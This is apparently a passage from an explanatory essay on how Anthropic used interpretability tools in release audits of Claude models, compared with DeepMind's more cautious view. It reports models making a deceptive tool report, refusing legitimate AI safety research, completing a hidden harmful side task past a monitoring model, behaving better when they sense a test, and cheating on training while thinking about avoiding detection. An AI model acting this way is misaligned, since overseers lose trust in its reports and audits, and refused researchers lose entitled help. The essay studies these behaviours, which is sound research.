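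The model's activations after it wrote "491" complicate this benign account. Deception features became active, and an oracle said the model was in the middle of a deceptive response. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't set out to deceive but then represented what it had written as misleading. The investigation changed the diagnosis, and a developer would reasonably treat a competing calculation differently from a habit of lying. Anthropic describes no repair, so it is unclear whether the better diagnosis led to a better fix.

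A second investigation concerned refusals. The UK AI Security Institute had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. On Anthropic's own test, the refusal rate fell from around 60 percent for the Claude 4.5 models to 14 percent for Opus 4.6. The researchers then examined a request that Opus 4.6 still refused, which was to help make safety tests more realistic. Features for harmful and deceptive requests became active as the model read the prompt, before it began to respond. This supports the view that the model mistook the request for an attack, and makes it less likely that its stated reasons were a pretext. But the analysis explains a refusal that remained after the rate fell, and Anthropic doesn't credit interpretability with the fall itself.

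Anthropic also monitored selected features during training. Features for awareness of being tested were active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from broken exercises, such as an empty database or a theorem that was false as stated, where the model began to treat the fault as a possible test. A developer could use these transcripts to find and repair faulty exercises, which requires much less certainty than making a claim about the model's motives.

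Other results make examining a model's internals more valuable. Testers told Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a weaker model that was monitoring it. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its written reasoning 26 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Opus 4.5. When the monitor could read that reasoning, Opus 4.6 still finished the task unnoticed in only 18 percent of runs. OpenAI later reported a decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that a newer model's reasoning can reveal less.

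### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it could behave well in an audit and misbehave in use, which could invalidate all the other tests. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet it was better at identifying which of two conversations was a test, answering correctly 80 percent of the time, against 62 and 72 percent for the older models.

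Natural language autoencoders can help estimate how often models are aware of being tested but don't say so. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, it found signs of this awareness in 16 percent of cases, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

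The low rate in real conversations suggests that the autoencoder doesn't describe everything as a test. But these conversations are an imperfect control, because people use Claude's website for many things besides programming. Real programming work of similar length and difficulty would be a better one. The descriptions can also be false, and nobody has a confirmed list of when Claude believed it was being tested to check them against.

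Anthropic's steering experiments provide more direct evidence that such awareness affects behaviour. The researchers recorded activations for pairs of prompts, for example one stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was having a conversation, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. When they suppressed the direction from this example pair in Opus 4.6 during simulated audits, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests from users or harmful instructions. Suppressing three other directions related to testing or fiction, and several unrelated ones, had much smaller effects. Even with suppression, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5 did without steering.

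Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave better because it thinks it is being tested, in which case the ordinary audits make it look safer than it is. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case doing so would also help in real use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because suppressing the direction would increase misbehaviour under both.

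Apollo Research, an outside organisation, saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its own brief tests of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic judged that its internal tools, improved tests and trial use together gave it enough evidence to release the model. It reports that none of the problems it found was serious enough to affect that decision.

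The later audit of Claude Mythos Preview also used natural language autoencoders. When the model cheated on a training task, their descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection, which would make the cheating more serious than a clumsy shortcut. As with Opus 4.6, the tools gave Anthropic a fuller account of the behaviour, but the published example does not include a fix or a retest.

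Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that built the models, the tools or both. The UK institute's test of Opus 4.6 lasted three working days and covered only a few kinds of sabotage. Nobody has audited one version of a model with internal tools and a similar version without them, then compared the faults that appeared in use. Without that comparison, a period with few faults after a release could be due to the internal tools, the ordinary tests or luck.

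### Two views of what interpretability can achieve

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception because a deceptive model would hide what the tester wants to see. He wants an examination, similar to a medical scan, with a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Developers would scan a model, fix the faults found and scan it again. He thinks this is very likely to be possible within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

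Amodei considered the work urgent because he thought very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan is ready. He conceded that much was still missing. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He opposed making such scans compulsory because nobody could yet specify what a law should require.

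Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more cautious in the same year, after finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. It gave up much of its work on them and turned from the hope of fully decoding models to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Part of the argument for this change is that if a method can't beat a simpler one on a task with a known answer, its more impressive accounts of a model's thinking deserve less trust, and researchers could spend their time better elsewhere.

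For misuse, the evidence favours DeepMind's approach. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. The methods that work today are probes, which detect many attacks but explain almost nothing about them. AuditBench, by a largely separate group of researchers that included several at Anthropic, also found little benefit from sparse autoencoders.

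The same standard is harder to apply to hidden motives, because nobody has labelled examples to train a probe on. Anthropic's audit game supports Amodei on this point, since the autoencoder's descriptions led to a motive that other tools almost never revealed. But the descriptions still failed more than 85 percent of the time, and the game tested only one planted motive, so the result falls far short of reliably detecting most problems.

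The release audits don't clearly support either position. Someone noticed from the model's outputs that it had given a false report about the tool, refused requests and replied in the wrong language, and the internal tools then helped to explain these problems. But nothing in the output revealed the model's unspoken awareness of tests. This finding is the best example so far of what Amodei hopes to find, and also the hardest to check.
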